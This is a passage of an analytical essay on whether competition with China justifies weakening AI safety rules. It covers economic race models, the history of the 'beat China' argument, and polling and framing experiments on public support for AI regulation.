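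The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese models are nonetheless close behind because of talented researchers, loopholes in export controls, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

If that is right, safety rules have little effect on how long the American lead lasts. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden White House adviser testifying on Anthropic's behalf, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025). Someone who believes this has good reason to oppose chip sales to China, but little reason to fear that a few weeks of testing in California will decide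 the contest.

China can also be close to the United States in AI without pursuing the same goal. Its main plan for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer describes it as a plan to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with demographic problems. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI by American methods would probably need. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers are more focused on several other AI races, such as making models efficient.

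Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and the five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths" towards it. An industrial plan wouldn't necessarily reveal military aims, and Anthropic says the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A country might also reach AGI without setting out to, by staying a few months behind the companies that are trying. Overall, there is strong evidence that China wants to compete but only weak evidence that its government is racing to build AGI.

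According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the best models will bring an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that widespread adoption and AI in physical products will matter more.

### How long would a lead last?

Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests that the bank's description of the American bet is a poor basis for policy. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. China also adopts new technology more slowly than its famous companies suggest, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

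Ding allows that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, but he doubts that organisations would adapt as quickly. He cites a small team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up what he calls "AI slop". He also mocks AGI as always two years away, a joke he first made in reply to an essay Amodei posted in January 2025 and repeated in May 2026. The joke has aged badly, since by September Amodei was saying that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer. Ding's point about adoption holds up better, because a country can have a very capable model long before its ministries and factories learn to use it. Hacking is an exception, because a model that finds vulnerabilities can be useful on the day its owner gets it.

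Even some advocates of American leadership in AI don't think the race has a finish line. Anthropic says the word "race" gives the false impression that one side will conclusively win, and expects a continuing contest. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions whether the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent advantage. A lead that brings large benefits for a year or two is still worth protecting. But in a continuing contest, a country that loses a month can make it up, and people who cite competition to oppose safety rules often treat a short delay as a permanent loss.

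### What would safety rules cost?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the idea that caution can be a competitive disadvantage. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, and a country may face a similar trade-off, particularly if it thinks other countries aren't taking comparable measures. But this reasoning doesn't show how large the disadvantage is. People who warn that safety testing will give China the lead seldom say how many weeks or dollars the testing would take, and good figures are scarce.

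Whether the competition argument is sound depends largely on the rule. A company that has to publish a safety plan needs some lawyers and researchers. A company that has to test a model before release may lose weeks of sales, but it can train the next model in the meantime. Only a limit on the speed of research is meant to slow development.

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much even a severe limit might slow a lab. It models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab that puts half its computing power into capability research gets through this period in 18 months, while a lab that puts in a quarter takes 22.1 months. Halving the share adds only about four months, partly because the lab's stock of chips keeps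 growing and partly because doubling research computing power less than doubles the pace.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario. Four months could use up most of a lead of "several months" but would be well within a lead of 12 to 24 months. A testing rule would presumably take far less time. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against a one-sided limit on speed than against testing, reporting or audits, which are most of what American legislators have proposed. Some rules might even lengthen the lead. If Chinese labs keep up by copying American models, requiring American labs to guard their models better would slow the Chinese labs.

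### Would China accept similar rules?

China already regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023 it has required them to submit many public generative AI services for security assessment, although these rules are more about controlling content than preventing catastrophe. It also signed the Bletchley declaration. Agreeing to limit the speed of development would be a much larger step. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September 2026 that China was calling the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic".

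American advocates of restraint don't usually propose that the United States stop alone. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's position notes that the company's idea of a pause depends on leading labs in several countries stopping together, with effective verification. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to check compliance. Before a dialogue planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress argued that it would be foolish not to find out whether China was willing. Conflicting reports left it unclear whether the AI talks would happen.

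American policy may also affect the answer. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed out that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Ding similarly thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation.

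According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper objects that racing also makes the other side more likely to race. If so, a government can't treat its rival's behaviour as fixed when it works out what it would lose by slowing down. China may well refuse to limit its AI development, but its behaviour while Washington was promising to win is weak evidence that it would.

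### What racing does to safety

Several economists have modelled how a race affects competitors' choices. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that are trying to build AGI. Each divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI brings catastrophe, or "doom", but delays its arrival.

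A firm that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its better chance of winning, while everyone shares the extra danger. Each firm therefore spends less on safety than it would if all the firms decided together. If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In an example with invented numbers, four firms are racing and a fifth is deciding whether to join. The winner gains 100 if all goes well, but if there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 200, including any that stayed out.

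| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff to the fifth firm |
|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 40% | −80 |
| It joins, with a one-in-five chance of winning | 42% | about −72 |
| It joins and is certain to win | 42% | −26 |

The fifth firm does better by joining the race, although joining makes the catastrophe slightly more likely and the firm would expect a net loss even if it were sure to win. In a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda similarly reasons that catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This also helps explain why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds all their competitors would let them slow down without falling behind.

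Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. The risk rises in a crowded market and falls when there are only a few firms, so a cap on computing power could backfire when there are few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of competitors or having a cautious public developer can help. A credible promise by one firm to go slower can also help, because its rivals then slow down too.

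Gan is less hopeful about such promises. In his model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the others slow only part of the way. With three labs racing, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, but it falls to 4.1 per cent under a common rule that stretches the 18 months to 69. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the calculation doesn't measure how dangerous AI is. It is more useful for showing how much less one lab can achieve by slowing down alone than a common rule can.

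The most awkward result for the competition argument comes from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning a prize, but the chance of catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. If a small technological edge is decisive enough, all players remove all restrictions, even if they value victory far less than they fear catastrophe. So the more firmly a government believes that the leader takes everything, the stronger its reason to reject safety rules and the more dangerous the race becomes. Arguing that the stakes of losing to China are high therefore doesn't settle whether the rules are worth having.

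In the same model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness. The gain from taking a little more risk is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five, because a small edge is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. A year later, Polborn and his co-authors found that adding competitors has the opposite effect. In their model, extra firms push a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Whether the United States would be safer with one national champion or several labs therefore depends on which model is more accurate.

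Two rivals will not necessarily keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep pace with safety research. If the danger is high enough, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

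Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a rival's willingness to slow down depends partly on how dangerous it believes AI to be and how much it can see. Requiring labs to disclose what they have built internally could then make mutual restraint easier. RAND modelled competition between states more directly and came to a gloomier conclusion, that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

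### Who has used the argument, and for what?

American fears of losing an AI race grew sharply in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. People have since used those fears to ask for very different things. Most of the examples below come from Transformer.

| Who | When | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2017 | Billions in government funding |
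| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 2018 | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | More research money, five times the Pentagon's AI spending, tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Biden administration | 2022 | Limits on China's access to advanced chips |
| Trump administration | 2025 | Fewer rules at home, more exports of American AI |
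| Nvidia | 2025 | Fewer controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI | 2025 | More data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training data |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation |

Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Zuckerberg warned that restrictions could leave America behind Chinese competitors. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had identified technology companies and the defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the "AI arms race". The defence companies Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI and also won large military contracts.

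The chip restrictions of October 2022, which came before ChatGPT, show how the competition argument can support government intervention. Some of Biden's advisers believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. On that view, it made sense both to deny China the chips and to monitor the American companies building the same technology. In 2023 the administration required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

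Trump's officials still framed AI as a race but redefined winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the success of DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard for whether China would do the same. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. If AGI isn't near, market share becomes a natural measure of success, and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how this led the government to let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China in the same summer that it published *Winning the Race*. The decision angered many national security experts.

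The belief that America must beat China doesn't settle whether a government should sell China chips or test models at home. Officials also need a view of how soon AGI will come and what leadership consists of, and the companies closest to these officials tend to have strong opinions on both.

The argument has been most useful to companies that want fewer rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a California safety bill, used it in 2024. According to Responsible Statecraft, Andreessen has said that policymakers move from supporting AI regulation to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he mentions China. Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Andreessen has a stake in the debate and both remarks are anecdotal, but they describe the kind of shift in attention that would have to happen for competition to displace safety.

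The competition argument also has a lot of funding. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about protecting the country's "competitive edge". In August of that year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that it thinks would help China gain AI superiority.

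### Do the people who make the argument believe it?

The article in Transformer draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to promote goals ranging from military partnerships to lighter regulation. They think the story misrepresents China's priorities, crowds out better policy and damages international cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. When he and Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", they found similar criticisms, including that the story exaggerates China's capabilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

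These critics have connections of their own. Hashim edits Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two institutions that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy of containing China. It has therefore funded people on both sides of this dispute, which makes it hard to dismiss the article as advocacy for its funder.

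The article accepts that some advocates of the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Jason Matheny may well be one of them. He researched existential risk at Oxford before working at the National Security Commission on AI, and his work helped lead to the 2022 chip controls. Given that background, he was probably not just making a sales pitch. He and others in the Biden administration seem to have worried about China partly because they took the dangers of advanced AI seriously.

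## Does the competition frame change what the public wants?

Donors who back the competition argument spend some of their money on advertisements and election campaigns. They presumably hope that hearing about China will make people want fewer AI rules at home, or at least not mind if legislators drop them.

In polls, most Americans say they would like their country to lead in AI, but most also choose safety when asked to pick between the two. Polls are less useful for showing whether hearing about a race changes anyone's mind. That takes an experiment, and nobody appears to have run one that tests exactly this.

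### How a frame can change an opinion

Some messages change what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard that included a two-sided conversation. Among audience members surveyed, the median estimate of the chance of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 per cent before the talk to 70 per cent afterwards. People who had known least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. The audience chose to attend a talk about AI risk, so the figures don't describe the general public.

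A frame can change an opinion and leave such estimates alone. Suppose a voter believes that a proposed safety rule would prevent serious harm and would also cost the United States some of its lead. What she thinks of the rule depends on how much each belief counts with her when someone asks. Researchers who study framing often write this as a sum:

*attitude = (value of first consideration × its weight) + (value of second consideration × its weight) + …*

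A consideration's value is how strongly it counts for or against the rule. Its weight is its share of her thinking at that moment, so the weights add up to one. In this invented example, preventing harm has a value of +4 and losing some of the lead has a value of −3.

| | Weight on preventing harm | Weight on keeping the lead | Attitude to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a safety message | 0.7 | 0.3 | +1.9 |
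| After a competition message | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

After the competition message, she slightly opposes the rule, though she still expects the same results from it. She switches from support to opposition when the weight she puts on preventing harm drops below three sevenths, or about 0.43.

Suppose instead that a speaker leaves the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 but convinces her that the rule would do twice as much damage to the lead. The value of that consideration goes from −3 to −6 and her attitude falls to +1.0, so she still supports the rule. With these numbers, getting her to think about China more often reduces her support more than convincing her that the rule is more damaging.

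A senator who describes China's newest model informs his listeners and also keeps China on their minds, and real speeches tend to have both effects. An experimenter who asks only about support for a rule can't tell which effect mattered, so it helps to ask about beliefs as well.

The weights in this model are different from salience. A voter who rarely thinks about AI can still give safety most of the weight when she does.

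### What the experiments found

A simple experiment could test the frame's effect by randomly assigning people to receive a message about China, a message about catastrophe or no message, then asking all of them about the same safety rule. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate that contrast, and the closest one is several years older.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told 2,000 Americans that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of roughly 500 read nothing more. Three other groups of about the same size each read a short news article as well:

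- One argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- One warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then responded to two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. The article about staying ahead made no detectable difference to either answer. Only the Musk article did, and it lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent.

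This is a shaky basis for saying that warnings about a race work better than appeals to win it. The Hawking article carried the same warning and had no clear effect, and with three articles and two statements, one of the six comparisons could have shown an effect by chance. A bigger problem is that even the control group had just read about a race with China. If that already brought competition to mind, the article about staying ahead would have added little. The statements also concerned weapons and diplomacy, although common safety standards were one example of cooperation.

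Zhang and Dafoe noticed that many people didn't regard the two policies as alternatives. Among those who wanted cooperation, 29 per cent also wanted more military investment. Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05 in the full sample, according to *Appendix C* of the survey report). The correlation was −0.12 among readers of the Musk article, which Zhang and Dafoe take as a sign that those readers saw more of a conflict between the policies, though −0.12 is still very weak.

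Reminding people in China of the rivalry did change one of their preferences. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users of either the competition in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Those users became more willing to share their data with private companies. Accepting less privacy is very different from accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, and Americans might react differently. But the result is some evidence that people become less cautious about their own country's firms when they think about a foreign rival.

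Another approach is to test whether one worry crowds out another. Critics of the safety frame have long complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats from AI. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none.

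The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. "Capability" is how capable people thought AI was of causing a harm, and "impact" is how serious they thought the harm would be if it happened. The adjusted p-value accounts for the project's 69 hypotheses, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
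|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, present harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
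| Likelihood of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

People who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it, but they didn't reliably become less worried about anything else. The closest result to a distraction effect was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. Whatever they had read, people still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

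Hoes and Gilardi didn't test the competition frame, but their result makes it less likely that a person's fear of China automatically displaces their fear of catastrophe, since participants could hold two worries at once. The result can't be extended to governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point, noting that the same experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A committee may have to cancel one hearing to add another on China, even if people can take on a new worry without giving one up.

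Two more experiments measured support for regulation directly, though neither was about China. In one, published in Science Communication in 2025, 829 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits and 877 read one on its risks, such as surveillance and lost jobs. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article on benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive but did not reduce support for regulation. Both articles changed what people expected from AI, so these effects come at least partly from changed beliefs. The articles were also much longer than a slogan. In an earlier experiment that used single sentences, a hopeful message raised support for developing AI from 58 per cent to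 just 59 per cent, and a gloomy one lowered it to 55 per cent.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found something similar with 2,142 Americans who read about AI's effects on the environment. Support for environmental regulation of AI companies was measured on a scale from −100 to 100. Bad news raised it by 5.4 points. Good news lowered it by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Good news had a much larger effect, of 15.4 points, on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling. Whether the news came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

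In both experiments, hearing good things about AI did little to reduce people's support for regulating it. If competition messages work the same way, they may be better at winning support for public investment in AI than at turning people against regulation. The comparison is imperfect because competition messages are usually warnings rather than good news. Andreessen, for example, tries to replace one fear with another when he claims that a Chinese victory is the greatest risk of AI, and neither experiment tested that kind of message.

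### Hearing both sides, and being asked again later

In most framing experiments, people read one side and answer questions a few minutes later. Outside the laboratory, they usually hear both sides. Research on other political issues has generally found that two frames of similar strength largely cancel out, and that people rely on the values they already held. In the invented example, a voter who hears both messages might end up with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Her attitude would be about +0.9, between the results of the two one-sided messages and still in favour of the rule. But a weak argument doesn't cancel a strong one, and may even backfire when people can compare the two.

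The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation shows people the arguments for and against a proposal before asking for their decision. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its report on a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, found people receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still supported five proposals for regulating AI at home. Seventy-nine per cent supported the most relevant one, which would require AI programs to pass a test before anyone uses them for important decisions in fields such as health care, banking and employment.

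The programme's summary of its consultation on pre-testing, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that majorities found four of the five arguments *against* the proposal convincing. Much larger majorities found the supporting arguments convincing. So people can find an objection to a rule convincing and still want the rule, as the weighting model predicts. The proposed tests are for things like bias, which fall outside the safety frame. The survey also measures people's views after they heard both sides, not how much the arguments changed those views.

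Time weakens framing effects too. When researchers resurvey the same people days or weeks later, much of the effect has usually faded, unless people heard the message again in the meantime. The latest message therefore has an advantage over earlier ones. People who had already thought hard about an issue have more stable opinions. The AI experiments measured opinions in the same survey that delivered the message, so the effects they found are probably closer to the maximum than to what would remain a month later.

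A campaign with a hundred million dollars can repeat its message many times, which no experimenter has done with the competition frame. But by 2026 politicians had been talking about a race with China for years, so one more article about it may add very little. An experiment would then find a small effect even if all that talk had already changed opinion a good deal. Comparing polls over time could help settle this, if pollsters had kept their questions the same.

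### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have mostly asked about American leadership in AI without mentioning trade-offs. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey from spring 2025 in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of that leadership from 0 to 10. Of these, 37 per cent gave it a 10, and 72 per cent gave it at least a 6. RAND, which funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts, concluded that the public appeared to agree that winning the race should be "a top national priority". The question can't support that conclusion, because respondents didn't have to rank leadership against any other priority.

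Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026. In *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent said somewhat important, and 22 per cent said not too important or not at all important. The 43 per cent looks much lower than RAND's 72 per cent, but opinion need not have cooled in the year between the surveys. RAND's figure counts everyone who picked a number in the upper part of its scale, and adding Pew's "somewhat" group to the first gives a similar total of 77 per cent. Many of the people in RAND's 72 per cent may therefore think leadership is only somewhat important.

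Pew also found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, while 33 per cent weren't sure. Estimates of the technology put American models some months ahead. Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey found a similar misjudgement, with 52 per cent rating China's AI research above average or the best in the world and 46 per cent saying the same of America's. The argument that rules would make the country lose its lead may be less persuasive to people who think the lead is already gone. But they might equally conclude that the country needs to move faster.

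Other pollsters have made people choose. The polling firm Change Research did so in March 2025 for *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. That December, Fox News asked registered voters about caution and speed (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit, put several choices to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

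| Poll | The cautious option | The other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if they slow innovation | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI gets riskier | 62% to 20% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, to manage risks | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
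| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |

Only Change Research's question included a downside for both options. The Fox question included a reason to want speed but, at least as Balara summarises it, no downside to caution. Someone who wants both careful development and a lead over China could easily choose the careful answer, which may be why the margin was so wide.

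The best way to test the competition argument is to ask people whether they would want stricter AI safety rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters this in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred the stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than other voters, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

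A May 2026 poll is the only one here in which safety did not win outright. It asked people to choose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if China developed faster, and beating China, even if this meant fewer safeguards. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement chose safety, while those who did identify with it split evenly, 42 per cent to 42. The competition argument therefore seems to count for more with his most committed supporters. They may have been following Trump, who has talked about AI as a race since returning to office.

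Many people who choose safety in these polls also care about competing with China. In Change Research's 2025 survey, 65 per cent of voters thought that preserving the American lead was a worthwhile goal, and 62 per cent wanted strict rules even if innovation slowed. These figures add up to 127 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 27 per cent must have held both views, and the true share is probably higher.

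The results are more mixed across demographic groups. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 56 per cent told Pew that leading in AI was very or extremely important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Older voters were also the most worried in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those under 35. Men, by contrast, care more about leading than women do but are less concerned about AI. Republicans also care more about leading than Democrats do and are somewhat less concerned.

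The alternative a poll offers can affect its results as much as any mention of China. The AI Policy Institute asked about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Sixty-three per cent chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21 per cent chose it over mandatory standards. People on either side of the debate over stopping AI could therefore quote one of these figures as proof that Americans agree with them.

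In the same poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and 72 per cent of Democrats supported mandatory *safety* testing before release, while 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats supported *national-security* testing of the most capable models. The two questions differed in other ways, so this isn't a proper experiment, but presenting safety rules as security measures doesn't seem to have won more support. It may still help with members of Congress, whose views a poll of the general public doesn't measure.

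Some poll sponsors had a stake in the answers. TIME described the AI Policy Institute in 2024 as an advocate of "a more cautious path" in AI development, and the institute's questions favour that position. In a June 2024 poll, the cautious option involved keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, while the alternative was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of Democrats and three quarters of Republicans chose caution, but the mention of terrorists made that option hard to reject. A 2026 poll that found AI guardrails more popular than leading China came from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work is threatened by AI, according to Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

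Two academics, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), got a similar result in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* without using a slogan for either side. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features vary at random. One feature was whether the policy put innovation or safety first. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety first, or roughly 56 per cent against 44. The other two features, public or private control and national or international rules, mattered about a quarter as much.

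The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and China had the weakest, which wasn't statistically significant. The 12-point gap is much smaller than the margins in most of the American polls, perhaps because people had to weigh three features at once and had no frightening alternative to reject. The policies covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and none mentioned losing a lead to another country, so the result concerns innovation in general. Lundgren and Tallberg also found a weaker preference for safety among people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs, the group that most legislators come from.

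This evidence doesn't rule out a slow shift in public opinion towards the competition argument, but there is little sign of one. Change Research found majorities for stricter rules both in March 2025, shortly after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and in April 2026. Between the two polls, the question's wording changed from making American companies less competitive to giving up the lead to China. That change could hide small shifts in support for safety rules, but it is unlikely to hide a collapse.

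### Wanting a rule and caring about it

A legislator may care less about what voters want on AI than about whether they will remember what she did, so the large majorities above may influence her less than their size suggests. Blue Rose Research, which tests how much political messages increase support for Democrats, ranked 39 issues by importance in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). AI came 29th, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

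Polls that ask about AI on its own give a very different impression. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports a Rainey Center poll in which 81 per cent of voters said it was essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But respondents didn't have to weigh AI against other subjects, and most people would probably call a plan important for many of those too.

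Questions about the pace of AI have a similar weakness. Blue Rose found that 57 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 26 per cent thought the pace was right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. That shows unease, but it doesn't show how many respondents would change their vote over it or whether they were thinking of catastrophe. The unease also depends on the wording. When Blue Rose asked about the "future development" of AI, 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic.

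Much of the rise in salience may come from worries about work. In the firm's March 2026 survey, 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. Respondents also chose between helping those workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives so that America would outcompete the rest of the world, even if the companies eliminated American jobs. They preferred helping workers by 58 per cent to 20, and Trump voters did so by 50 to 24. The wording of the second option makes competitiveness look unattractive, but the result still suggests that the competition frame can lose to concerns unrelated to catastrophe. A legislator who notices that voters are anxious about AI may respond with a jobs bill.

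Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey, published in 2019, put the chance that a US–China AI arms race would affect large numbers of Americans at 60 per cent. They gave the same figure for a failure to make AI's values match people's, and rated the two almost equally important. Surveillance and data privacy worried them more than either. Out of 15 global risks, only climate change had a lower average rating for impact than harmful consequences of AI, which suggests that people weren't very concerned about AI at the time.

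By June 2026, 74 per cent of likely voters had told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue. They may well be right, but their forecast doesn't measure how many of them would vote against a candidate in the 2026 midterm elections because she ignored safety.

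## Do frames and public concern change what legislators attend to?

Legislators set the policy agenda, and they may disagree with voters about AI or spend their time on other things. The available survey evidence on elected officials points more towards the second. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

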